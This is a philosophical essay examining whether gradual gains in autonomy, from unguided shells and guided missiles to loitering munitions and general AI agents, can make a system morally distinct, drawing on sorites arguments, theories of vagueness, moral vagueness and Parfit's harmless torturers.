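# Whether Gradual Gains in Machine Autonomy Can Produce a Morally Distinct Kind of System

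## The series from guided bombs to autonomous agents

A machine's autonomy is the extent to which it carries out a task without a human deciding or approving its steps. Weapons have gained autonomy slowly. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, trace guided weapons back to a German torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered toward the noise of a ship's propeller. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can shoot down missiles without an order for each shot. Software is also gaining autonomy, moving from assistants that suggest an action to agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. In November 2026 they extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations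 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

One argument about this history is that each new system is only slightly more autonomous than the one before, and a change that small cannot turn something acceptable into something wrong. If so, no line separates a guided bomb from a machine that chooses whom to attack, or an office assistant from an agent that acts alone, and people who object to the most autonomous machines cannot say where in the series their objection starts to apply.

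Eason (2021) makes a version of this argument in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, placing weapons on a continuum from the crossbow to the autonomous drone and asking critics where on it the problem begins. Anderson and Waxman have a more practical purpose in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They expect autonomy to arrive "one small automated step at a time" and conclude that rules should develop along with the technology and that a ban would be a mistake.

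Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe how a weapon might become autonomous in small steps. At first, a robot spots an enemy weapon and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to pull the trigger. In the next version, the robot starts the attack and the soldier can only veto it. Then the robot fires without asking, unless it estimates that the harm to civilians will exceed a set level. Eventually the human role is "vanishingly small". They describe the tipping point between a highly automated system and an autonomous one as thin and unstable.

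The unclear boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can also worry people who want limits. *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015), an article on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, says the official distinction makes no real difference. It warns that an army could label almost any weapon "semi-autonomous" and continue as before.

### The ten systems

The argument is easier to test on specific systems. The ten below run from an unguided shell to a general agent with a broad aim, and each entry lists what a human still decides.

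1. An unguided artillery shell. The gunner decides on the target, the aim and the moment of firing.
2. A bomb that steers to preset coordinates, such as the American JDAM. A human decides which point on the ground it should hit.
3. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, fired at a chosen radar. A human decides which radar to destroy.
4. A missile that locks on after launch. The pilot decides which aircraft to attack, and shoots so that only that aircraft will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on.
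5. The same missile with wider settings, so that it can take any member of a class of targets in an area. A human decides on the class and the area.
6. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. A human decides when to turn on its automatic mode and when to stop it.
7. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, meaning a weapon that flies around an area looking for something to attack. A human decides where it searches and which radar signatures count as hostile.
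8. A loitering munition that recognises targets with a learned classifier, software that developers train on examples. Humans decide on the examples, the kind of target and the place of launch.
9. A network that divides sensing, deciding and firing among its parts. A human decides on the rules and switches the network on.
10. A general agent with a broad aim, such as defending a coast or keeping a company's computers secure. A human decides on the aim and on any limits, and the agent works out the rest.

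Eason would find some autonomy even at step 1, because a gust of wind can carry a crossbow bolt off course and a machine gun's bullets may land anywhere within 10 feet of the aiming point at 800 yards. This is a poor starting point for a scale of autonomy. When wind moves a bolt, the archer loses some control over it, but the weapon doesn't gain any control or perform a task.

In steps 2 to 4, the weapon only improves the aim at a target that a human has already picked. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concludes that such weapons do not select targets. In step 5, someone widens the settings under which the missile may lock on, so the human now chooses a kind of target rather than a particular one. This step may require no new hardware, and it may be the smallest engineering change on the list.

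In automatic mode, the Phalanx searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, without an operator's input during the engagement. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, explains that navies want this mode for when there are too many incoming threats for a person to handle. An operator normally picks the targets but turns the mode on in those cases. The Phalanx comes this late in the series because a single human decision can cover any number of engagements, though one could reasonably place it before step 5, since a sailor is watching it.

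The usual example of step 8 is the Turkish-made Kargu-2. A United Nations panel of experts described it as having a "fire, forget and find" capability after its reported use against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. Sari notes that the panel's account does not establish that the weapon did the earlier work of developing and validating targets on board. The Libyan case is therefore weak evidence of what any particular drone did, though such a system is plausible. A person can read through the Harpy's library of hostile signatures, but a system with a learned classifier raises a further question. Duck of Minerva asks whether a human who picked the training data has thereby "selected" the targets, and answers that common sense would say no.

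The last two steps go beyond a single weapon. The draft United Nations wording of June 2026 already refers to weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components", which allows for a network like the one in step 9. The closest system to step 10 in the military literature is a planning system that Horowitz imagines. A human would activate it after deciding to fight a war, or even to help decide whether to fight one. It would estimate the chance of winning, plan the operation and direct other systems, human or robotic, to attack. Horowitz knew of no such system, even in research.

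### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe autonomy by where the human stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. Scharre and Horowitz define the three standard terms. With a human *in the loop*, the machine does part of the job and waits for human input before continuing. With a human *on the loop*, it does the whole job while somebody watches and can intervene. With a human *out of the loop*, it does the whole job and nobody can intervene. They apply the terms to selecting and engaging specific targets, which puts the guided weapons of steps 2 to 4 in the first group, the Phalanx in its automatic mode in the second and the Harpy in the third.

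The same equipment can move between groups. Eason describes four modes of Aegis, an American ship defence system that fires missiles. In the manual mode, a human directs each engagement. Two others automate more of the preparation but still require a human to act before firing. In the fourth, "Auto Special", the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless somebody stops it. The crew also writes rules for different situations before the ship sails, and the captain approves them. Eason takes this as evidence that human intentions still guide the system in its most automatic mode. They do, but only through rules set in advance, without anyone having considered the particular aircraft approaching.

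Humans on the loop can have very little control. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the operators of fast defensive systems may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement and only able to stop the next one. According to the Future of Life Institute, Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that humans are "effectively" out of the loop. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often refer to such a requirement.

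### The landmine and the dimensions of autonomy

A landmine is a very crude weapon that explodes when pressure closes a switch. If the series ranked systems by sophistication, the mine would sit near the unguided shell. But no human picks its victim, and once it is armed, no human is in the loop or on the loop. If the series ranks systems by how little a human decides about who gets hurt, the mine belongs near the Harpy or beyond it, because it may lie in the ground for years.

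Lawyers tend to exclude mines from the discussion by reading the word "select" narrowly. Anderson and colleagues distinguish a weapon that is merely "triggered" from one that makes a "selection among" targets, and Sari similarly treats a mine as reacting to its surroundings without comparing possible targets. This is a fair account of what the mine does, but it doesn't change what the person who laid it has decided, and in that respect the mine resembles step 7 more than step 3.

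Scharre and Horowitz set mines apart for a different reason. A mine is simple and predictable, it stays put, and the person who placed it usually knows where it is. They make an exception for the encapsulated torpedo mine, which lies on the seabed until a ship passes and then releases a torpedo to chase it. This weapon can move, so they consider it closer to a loitering munition.

This suggests that autonomy is more than one scale. Scharre and Horowitz note that the word can refer to the human's relationship to the machine, the machine's complexity, or its task. A mine and a toaster are alike in the first two respects, since both run on a simple switch with nobody supervising, but their tasks differ. For similar reasons, the United States has opposed defining autonomous weapons by "levels" of autonomy and prefers to focus on the function the machine performs.

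Dividing these systems further helps in judging them morally. They differ in what people delegate to them, for how long, and over what area. They also differ in how predictably they behave and how easily a human can stop them or reverse what they have done.

| System | What people delegate | For how long | Over what area | How predictably | How reversibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Who sets it off | Possibly years | One spot | Very simple rule, unknown victim | Only by finding and clearing it |
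| Anti-radiation missile at a chosen radar | The final aim | Minutes | The flight path | Known target | Little or no chance after launch |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Which incoming objects to shoot | While the mode is on | Around the ship | Fixed rules | Override switch, perhaps too late for the first shots |
| Harpy | Which radar to destroy | Hours | A preset search area | Fixed rules, unknown target | Little or no chance when it runs alone |
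| General agent | The means and the intermediate goals | Until it finishes or someone stops it | Wherever it has access | Hard to foresee | Depends on what it has done |

The systems rank differently depending on the column. The mine has the longest duration and the smallest area. A general agent that drafts documents may take only actions its user can undo, while a missile with far less freedom kills people.

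How long a weapon can search, and over how large an area, can matter more than how advanced it is. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American anti-radiation missile that also hunts radars. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes at most, so a pilot who fires it without a particular radar in mind will probably waste it. The Harpy can stay up for at least 2.7 hours, some 36 times as long, which gives it time to search for a target. A human can therefore launch it without knowing of a particular radar, even if its sensor and software are no more advanced than the HARM's.

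Horowitz observes that a Harpy will destroy a radar whether it stands on a military base or on top of a school. The Harpy's rule is perfectly predictable, but the result may still surprise the person who launched it if they did not know where the radar was.

### Four meanings of "morally distinct"

In this debate, a difference in kind changes which moral reasons or rules apply, while a difference of degree changes only how strongly the same ones apply. People who say that autonomy eventually produces a morally distinct kind of system may mean any of four things, and whether they are right depends on which one they mean.

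The critics may mean that autonomous weapons introduce a new wrong. Some opponents hold that leaving a life-and-death decision to a machine violates human dignity, even when the machine makes no mistakes. Eason's reply that human soldiers also make mistakes does not answer this objection. If the objection is sound, it applies wherever the victim is a person whom no human picked, which does not correspond to any one step in the series. It covers an anti-personnel mine but not a Phalanx shooting at a missile.

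They may mean that a different rule should apply. Such a rule can be justified even if the weapons involve no new kind of wrong, because extra risk is reason enough for extra checks. Eason reports that the US Defense Department requires special approval for autonomous weapons that are offensive or designed to target humans. Conversely, Anderson and colleagues accept that autonomous weapons have special features but conclude that states can adapt the existing law of war to them. Whether a different rule should apply depends on its purpose and how well people could follow it.

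They may mean that responsibility shifts. Horowitz imagines a robot soldier that clears a building and kills the civilians inside. Its programmer never foresaw the situation, and its commander could not reasonably have predicted what it did. This would be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has made such gaps central to the debate. Horowitz thinks the problem hardly arises with munitions, because a person still fires them at what they believe is a proper target. He thinks rules and training might prevent it in armed vehicles and aircraft, but he sees a serious risk with systems that plan whole operations. On this account, responsibility weakens gradually as people understand less of what they have started. It can also fail early in the series, with systems that people supervise. In 2003 an American Patriot missile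 battery, one such system, shot down allied aircraft, and nobody was held personally accountable for the malfunction.

Or they may mean that the machine itself becomes a moral agent, able to do wrong and deserve blame, or something whose treatment matters for its own sake. Scharre and Horowitz avoid the issue by using "decision" only for what humans do. According to Eason, Sparrow imagines future robots with something like desires, beliefs and values, and such machines might seriously raise the question. But a robot like that could need human approval for every shot, while a landmine needs none, so being further along the series is not by itself evidence of moral standing.

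## The sorites argument against drawing a line

The argument that no line runs through the series has the same form as a puzzle about heaps. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap doesn't seem to make it one. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. A sorites argument is any argument that reaches a seemingly false conclusion by repeating a step that seems too small to matter.

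For the ten systems, it goes like this:

- System 1, the unguided shell, is acceptable.
- For every system in the series, if it is acceptable, so is the next, slightly more autonomous one.
- Therefore system 10, the general agent with a broad aim, is acceptable.

"Acceptable" here means that people who take ordinary care may use the system for its intended purpose. If A(n) stands for "system n is acceptable", the premises are A(1) and, for every n from 1 to 9, "if A(n), then A(n+1)". Applying the second premise nine times leads validly from A(1) to A(10). The second premise is called the *tolerance premise*, and nearly all the philosophical work on the puzzle concerns what is wrong with it.

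Ten systems are too few to make the premise convincing, because some of the gaps between them are large, but a defender of the argument can fill the gaps with hypothetical systems. The Harpy can stay in the air at least 9,450 seconds longer than the HARM missile, and there could be a version of the missile for every second in between. Hardly anyone would say that one more second of fuel turns an acceptable weapon into an unacceptable one, but together those seconds separate a missile that needs a known target from a weapon that searches for one.

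People also apply the tolerance premise to the end of the scale. According to *AI companies and the 99% lethal autonomous weapons myth*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, there is often no real practical difference between a fully autonomous weapon and a 99% autonomous one, even though the legal difference is massive. A commenter asked whether we are "just doomed because we can't make relevant distinctions".

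### One premise, two conclusions

The heap argument also runs backwards. A million grains make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap. The argument about machines can be reversed in the same way. Suppose somebody is certain that system 10 is wrong. By the tolerance premise, if system 9 were acceptable, system 10 would be too, so system 9 is also wrong. By the same reasoning, seven more steps show that the guided bomb (system 2) is wrong, and one more shows that the shell is too.

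Both directions use the same tolerance premise. By itself, the premise rules out only an acceptable system followed by an unacceptable one. A conclusion about any particular weapon also requires a judgement about one end of the series. For example, a reader could take the LessWrong post as a reason to allow fully autonomous weapons or as a reason to ban the 99% ones.

A defender of autonomous weapons might answer that most people, except for pacifists, accept that an army may sometimes fire a shell, while the wrongness of system 10 is in dispute. This is a reasonable point, but it makes the argument depend on how confident people are about each end of the series. Someone who is confident about both ends can reject the tolerance premise instead. If system 1 is acceptable and system 10 is not, then by ordinary logic an acceptable system must be followed by an unacceptable one somewhere in the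 series. Beall summarizes the difficulty in *Vague Intensions*: "Utility demands cutoffs; Tolerance prohibits cutoffs." Vague words are useful because they mark real distinctions, but they don't seem to allow a cutoff at any particular place.

Everyone agrees that a million grains make a heap, so we know that the argument about heaps contains a mistake before we find it. But people disagree about whether system 10 is morally wrong. Finding the mistake therefore removes one reason for thinking that the most autonomous machines can't be morally wrong or differ in kind from a guided bomb, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong or that they do differ in kind.

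That reason is the continuum fallacy, the mistake of inferring that two things don't really differ because there is no sharp boundary between them. Eason's question about where on the continuum the problem begins is a fair request for a criterion. But there may still be a problem even if a critic cannot name the exact weapon where it begins.

### How theories of vagueness block the argument

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Philosophers agree that sorites arguments rely on vagueness but disagree about how, and their theories differ on what a line between acceptable and unacceptable machines would be.

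**Epistemicism.** Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. In their view the tolerance premise is false because the series has a last acceptable missile, perhaps the one that can fly for exactly 3,417 seconds, though nobody can find out which one it is. Williamson argues that the boundary of a vague word depends on how all its speakers are inclined to use it, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Someone who guessed the boundary correctly would be right only by luck, because it would have fallen elsewhere if people had used the word slightly differently. We can know that a missile is acceptable only if its near neighbours are acceptable too, so we cannot know whether the missiles closest to the line are acceptable.

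Even supporters of epistemicism admit that it is hard to believe, since it implies that loose habits of speech fix a boundary to the nearest second. But if it is true, anyone who demands that critics say where the line is wants them to identify something that exists but that no one could ever identify.

**Supervaluationism.** Fine gives the classic statement of this theory in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. He observes that people can make a vague sentence true or false by making it precise in different ways, and concludes that the original sentence is neither. Suppose the ordinary meaning of "acceptable" allows us to set the limit on flight time anywhere from 10 to 90 minutes. A sentence is true if it is true wherever we set the limit, so "The five-minute missile is acceptable" is true. "The forty-minute missile is acceptable" is true for some limits and false for others, so it is neither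 true nor false.

Every setting of the limit produces a last acceptable missile, so the sentence "there is a last acceptable missile" is true and the tolerance premise is false. But different settings produce different missiles, so it isn't true of any particular missile that it is the last acceptable one. The theory therefore explains why nobody can point to the step where the argument fails. A strange consequence is that a "there is" statement can be true although no example of it is. The range of settings is also a problem, because the ordinary meaning of "acceptable" doesn't settle whether the lowest allowable limit is 10 minutes or nine minutes and 59 seconds.

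**Degree theories** allow a sentence to be partly true. Suppose there are 101 missiles, numbered 0 to 100, each able to fly 94.5 seconds longer than the one before. Suppose also that "missile 0 is acceptable" is true to degree 1, "missile 1 is acceptable" to degree 0.99, and so on down to degree 0 for missile 100. The argument needs 100 conditionals of the form "if missile n is acceptable, so is missile n+1". In one standard version of the theory, a conditional's degree of truth is 1 minus any drop in truth from its first half to its second. The conditional from missile 25 to missile 26 is true to degree 1 − (0.75 − 0.74), or 0.99, and so are all the others. People who accept any one of them are therefore very nearly right.

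Kenton Machina and Dorothy Edgington give different explanations of how 100 nearly true premises lead to a false conclusion. Machina counts an argument as valid only if its conclusion is at least as true as its least true premise. Here the least true premise has degree 0.99 and the conclusion has degree 0, so the argument is invalid. Edgington keeps the ordinary rules of logic and accepts that the argument is valid. In her system, degrees of truth behave like probabilities, and the conclusion of a valid argument can fall short of full truth by as much as the sum of its premises' shortfalls. If each conditional is read as denying only that one missile is acceptable and the next is not, each falls short by 0.01. One such shortfall is negligible, but 100 of them add up to 1, which is enough to make the conclusion completely false.

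An obvious objection is that these numbers are invented, but the losses at the individual steps must add up to 1 however unevenly acceptability falls from 1 to 0 along the series. The Stanford Encyclopedia also lists the problem of explaining what a degree of truth is. On the degree view, the series declines gradually from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable, and a line describes that poorly.

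Contextualists think that the standard for applying a vague word shifts as people use it. Suppose an official judges the missiles one at a time. Neighbouring missiles look the same side by side, so it would be silly to approve one and reject the other. On Diana Raffman's account, the official's judgement flips at some point. The official is then inclined to reject the new missile and also several approved a moment earlier, and so never gives neighbours different verdicts by the same standard. Hans Kamp, who introduced the approach in 1981, held that every step is true in the context in which someone considers it, but that the general premise is false because no single context can consistently contain it along with the facts about both ends of the series.

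Critics reply that this explains why people find the argument persuasive but doesn't show what is wrong with it. The explanation is still useful. A review board will never see a reason to stop if it compares each new weapon only with the last one it approved, but it might if it compares each one with the first.

**Nihilism.** Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler accepted the conclusion of the heap argument in 1979. In their view, no number of grains makes a heap because there are no heaps, and words like "bald" and "rich" also apply to nothing. Nihilism is the only one of these five theories that removes the distinction between the two ends of the series. The other four set no limit on how much a guided bomb can differ from a machine that chooses whom to attack.

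Nihilism does little to help defend autonomous weapons. If the reasoning shows that nothing is an autonomous weapon, it also shows that nothing is a guided bomb, a civilian or an excessive loss of life, since all these terms are vague. Nihilism also threatens the argument's starting point, because if nothing is acceptable, the shell isn't either. The sorites argument works equally well against "wrong" and "acceptable", so it gives a nihilist no reason to treat only "wrong" as empty and conclude that everything is acceptable.

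### Whether moral facts can be indeterminate

Philosophers developed these theories mainly for words like "bald" and "heap", but "acceptable" is a moral word. Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, argues that moral words have all the usual symptoms of vagueness. One person can be more honest than another, though nobody can say by exactly how much, and one small lie doesn't make an honest person dishonest. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roy Sorensen. Taking 5,000 millilitres of blood from somebody for a test is wrong, and taking one millilitre less doesn't seem to make it right, but taking only one millilitre is fine.

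Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, discusses an apple called Kidd's Orange Red, which is on the border between orange and red. People worry about whether a doubtful act is permissible in a way they don't worry about whether the apple is really red, and Schoenfield thinks a theory of moral vagueness has to explain why.

Schoenfield argues that if moral facts are part of the basic structure of the world, independent of how anyone thinks or talks, then moral vagueness is in the world too. If the vagueness of "permissible" came from our undecided use of the word, small changes in usage would change what it refers to. A couple agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible could then, in principle, get their answer from an anthropologist with enough survey data about how their neighbours use the word. This seems absurd, so the reference of "permissible"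 must not shift so easily. But if more settled usage couldn't make the word precise, its vagueness would survive in a perfect language, and Schoenfield concludes that its source is in the moral facts. The same example counts against Williamson's explanation of hidden lines, which also relies on boundaries that move with usage.

Other philosophers dispute the conclusion. Sud, in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, replies that a realist can explain the vagueness through language alone, if a moral word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning about what to do. Wen argues that the reference of moral words does shift, and that this is compatible with a minimal form of realism. The dispute is unresolved, but only people who think moral facts are independent of us need to settle it.

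The anthropologist example is useful in the weapons debate whichever side is right. A survey of officers and diplomats might well settle what "autonomous weapon" means, and a treaty could settle it by defining the term, but neither would settle whether launching one is acceptable. People can resolve some of the apparent deadlock over where autonomy begins by choosing a definition, but some of it is about morality, which isn't a matter of choice.

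Constantinescu argues against the view that moral properties are real but cannot be reduced to natural ones. He argues that if such properties are vague, they either depend on us or are reducible after all, and if they are sharp, they have unknowable boundaries. To show how odd those boundaries would be, he imagines a therapist who interrupts a day with his family to help a patient in distress. Spending an hour with the patient is clearly permissible, and spending eight hours is clearly not. If the boundary is sharp, there might be some nanosecond, four hours in, after which the therapist is acting wrongly. A perfectly informed observer would praise him for leaving just before it and blame him for leaving just after.

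Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, draws a related conclusion about epistemicism. If a difference of one millisecond can separate a permissible act from a wrong one, then being permissible can't always matter as much as we thought. Theodore Sider had made the same point about vague words in general. So if there is an exact last acceptable missile, the step just past it makes little moral difference. How far a weapon lies past that line does matter, so there could be a grave objection to the Harpy or to system 10 even if the hidden line were near the HARM.

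### Whether a moral difference needs a sharp basis

Someone could reject the sorites argument about baldness but still defend it about morality because borderline moral cases, unlike borderline baldness, can require a decision. An army must either launch a weapon or not, and a difference with such consequences seems to need a definite basis. Constantinescu notes that Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, held that every legal question has a determinate answer and later extended the claim to ethics. Schoenfield describes a similar worry about moral views on which it is wrong to harm one person for the sake of a few others but permissible to do so to save a vast number. Anthony Ellis and Larry Alexander object that any particular threshold would be unacceptably arbitrary.

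Requiring moral differences to have sharp boundaries would rule out many that almost everybody recognises. In one of Schoenfield's examples, a father is watching his two-year-old daughter in a city park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and no particular second in between seems to make the difference. If the requirement held, he would either be free to ignore her for five minutes or be forbidden to look away for even one second. It is much more plausible that the requirement is mistaken.

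The English philosopher Samuel Clarke gave a good reply in his lectures of 1704–5, which Dougherty quotes in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*. He pointed out that two colours can shade into each other so gradually that even a skilled eye can't find the boundary, and yet they differ "not in degree only but entirely in kind". He thought the same of right and wrong. The comparison refutes the claim that a gradual series rules out a difference in kind, though it doesn't prove that any two machines differ in this way.

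Some moral theories provide sharp boundaries. On a strict Kantian view, the first lie is already a violation. Schoenfield gives the example of a utilitarianism that always requires whatever act produces the most pleasure, as long as it isn't vague which act that is. Someone who holds such a theory can consistently demand a sharp basis, but the argument about machines would still fail. If the rule were that a human must pick every individual target, for instance, the tolerance premise would be false between systems 4 and 5, where the human begins to choose a class of targets. The sorites argument assumes both that morality requires a sharp basis and that there is none anywhere in the series. A person who accepts both claims has to say the same about the father in the park.

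Constantinescu proposes a more careful principle, the proportionality constraint, under which two things can't differ greatly morally unless they also differ greatly in the underlying facts. Just as losing a nanometre doesn't make a long pencil short, one more second of fuel is unlikely to turn a morally acceptable missile into an atrocious one. But the HARM and the Harpy differ by 9,450 seconds of fuel, so the constraint allows a great moral difference between them.

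The constraint also doesn't specify how to measure the underlying facts. The step from system 4 to system 5 is a tiny engineering change, but it makes a large difference to what the pilot is left to decide. Similarly, a patient who says "stop" during an operation makes very little sound, but that word may end the surgeon's permission to continue. Constantinescu could answer that withdrawing consent is a large change in the facts even though the sound is small. That seems right, so anyone who calls each step toward autonomy small has to say what they are measuring.

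### Acting in a borderline case

If setting a loitering munition to search for 40 minutes is a borderline case of acceptable use, a commander who learns this still has to decide whether to launch it. Dougherty makes the point by comparing a reddish-orange patch with a 19-week foetus. Once I know what the patch looks like and that our conventions for "red" don't cover it, I have nothing left to wonder about. But if I have to decide whether to end the life of the foetus, learning that our conventions for "permissible" don't cover the case doesn't help me decide.

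It helps to find out first whether the case is borderline because of missing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes cases that only a particular method of inquiry fails to settle from absolute borderline cases, which no method can settle. Testing can help if the commander doesn't know how often the munition mistakes a weather radar for a military one, but it won't remove a doubt that remains when all the facts are in.

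What to do then depends partly on which theory of vagueness is right. A commander who accepts epistemicism should treat the case as uncertainty about a fact and compare the two possible mistakes. Launching might expose people to a danger that nobody had a right to impose on them, but holding back might spare a radar that guides missiles to friendly aircraft, so the comparison won't always favour caution.

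If no hidden fact determines where the line falls, the commander can't go wrong by missing one, but still needs a policy for borderline cases. A permissive policy would allow anything that isn't definitely wrong, and a strict one would allow only what is definitely acceptable. The logic of vagueness favours neither, and whether the system's actions can be reversed seems a better guide to choosing between them. The strict policy suits a weapon that no one can call back, while the permissive one may be good enough for an office agent whose user can undo what it does.

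Ruth Chang describes some hard choices differently. She holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Dougherty illustrates this with the creativity of Michelangelo and Mozart. John Broome thinks that in such cases it is just vague which option is better. On either view, a person who picks one option needn't be making a mistake, and some hesitation beforehand is appropriate. Constantinescu remarks that we praise people for being decisive but criticise those who don't feel the force of a real conflict.

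People can often avoid the borderline region. The therapist could go home after an hour, while staying is still clearly permissible. The commander could shorten the search to ten minutes, shrink the area, or use a weapon that requires confirmation before it attacks. The patient would then get less help and the munition would find fewer radars, but neither the therapist nor the commander would have to act on a doubtful permission.

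Repeated decisions are more dangerous than single ones, because someone who always allows the next borderline step on the grounds that it hardly differs from the last will eventually arrive at something clearly wrong. The best-known example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who accepts one imperceptible increase in pain after another in exchange for money. The sensible precaution is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it even when the next step looks harmless. There is good reason to have such a point, though exactly where it falls may be arbitrary, as with a legal age of 18.

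### Many dimensions, many orderings

The discussion so far has assumed that the machines can be placed in a single order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a sorites argument needs a series arranged along a dimension that determines whether the word applies. Height alone determines whether someone is "tall", but "bald" depends on both the number of hairs and their arrangement. In an example Dougherty borrows, Alfred has 1,000 hairs spread across his head and Bert has 1,500, all just above his ears, and it is vague which of them is balder.

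"Autonomous" is at least as complicated. In *O definícii autonómnych zbraňových systémov*, a Slovak article on defining autonomous weapons, Koniar (2024) distinguishes an approach based on the relationship between human and machine from one based on the complexity of the machine's decision-making. He argues that neither, as it stands, gives a definition that regulation could rest on. The two approaches also rank weapons differently, as with the landmine.

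The tolerance premise refers to "the next, slightly more autonomous" system, but when autonomy has several dimensions, there may be no single next system. If each of the five dimensions in the earlier table had only a low and a high setting, there would be 120 orders in which to turn them all up. An engineer who starts with duration soon has something like a landmine, and may run into a serious moral objection while the technology is still crude. An engineer who starts by delegating the choice of targets, but only for a few minutes and only against missiles approaching a ship, can go much further before anyone objects. The level of autonomy at which machines become unacceptable may therefore differ from one route to the next.

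This makes the tolerance premise harder to defend, because a step has to be small on every morally relevant dimension. It doesn't fully refute the sorites argument, though. A defender can still hold four dimensions fixed and increase the fifth by a second or a metre at a time, as with the missiles, and answering that version requires the theories of vagueness.

Some cases are borderline because they have only some of a cluster of features, not because they fall in the middle of a scale. Dougherty suggests that being a morally responsible person may consist in having several capacities, such as rationality, self-governance and the ability to act on moral considerations, and that someone with only two of these might be a borderline case. Human control over a weapon may work similarly. A ship's crew can switch off a Phalanx but don't choose each target, while a pilot who fires an anti-radiation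 missile at a known radar chooses the target but can't stop the missile. Each has part of what we mean by control, and there may be no fact about which has more.

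## How small differences can add up to a difference in kind

The logic of vagueness allows a gradual series to end in something very different from its start, but it doesn't explain how this would happen. Small harms or risks may add up. A machine may pass a point beyond which one rule applies equally to every system. Or several features that are harmless separately may be wrong in combination. These possible explanations support different claims about autonomous machines, and none supports all four things people may mean by "morally distinct".

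### Harms too small to notice

In Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. As White (2017) describes the case, he gets $10,000 each time he turns the dial up by one setting, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. By setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to switch the device off. He prefers each setting to the one before it, yet he prefers the first to the last, so his preferences are circular.

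One reply is that the steps only seem imperceptible. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest giving the self-torturer a trial period to experience the settings in different orders and describe each one many times. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, illustrate the idea with a setting he calls "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and a neighbour he describes so 96% of the time. He describes the first and last settings completely differently, so some neighbours must differ in this way. He should then expect slightly more pain from such a step, and at some point another payment will no longer make up for it.

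Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this gives the wrong answer about single offers. They imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as a late setting on the dial. He is offered $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't feel. Surely he can reasonably accept, although a self-torturer at the same level of pain, with more offers to come, may have good reason to stop. In their view, avoiding agony is a "vague project", like writing a book. A writer can take any one afternoon off and still finish the book, but will never finish if they take every afternoon off.

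They also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets every earlier turn of the dial and expects no later one. He seems rational at each step, yet he ends up in agony. A review board that compares each new weapon only with the last one it approved is in much the same position.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers small steps taken by different people. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers turns a switch a thousand times on a different victim. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, but none of these "Harmless Torturers" makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that each acts just as wrongly as in the old days.

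Parfit considered two explanations. If pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, each torturer adds a little pain to each of a thousand people, as much in total as one torturer used to inflict on one person. If it can't, each torturer still belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. Parfit believed that pain can worsen unnoticed, and he argued that denying this has implausible consequences. Suppose thirsty men can't notice an extra thousandth of a pint of water. If an unnoticed change never makes thirst less bad, and "at least as bad as" carries over from one comparison to the next, then a man who drinks a whole pint is no better off than one who drinks a tenth of a pint.

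The choice between these explanations matters when only one person acts. In Parfit's case of the Single Torturer, the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, and one torturer presses the button once, knowing that nobody else will. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong but knew many people who disagreed, so he preferred the explanation that appeals to the group. Four years later, in a draft called *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) changed his mind and said we never need to appeal to what a group does together. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with him that people shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of others, but finds all three of his main arguments highly questionable. The verdict that the Harmless Torturers act wrongly is therefore more secure than any explanation of it.

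The case helps us think about responsibility. Suppose twenty companies each supply a component that removes a little human control from a weapon, and each says that its component made no real difference. If Parfit is right, this is a poor excuse for any company that knows what the others are doing. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that there is a responsibility gap, since it implies that many people are at fault where no one seemed to be.

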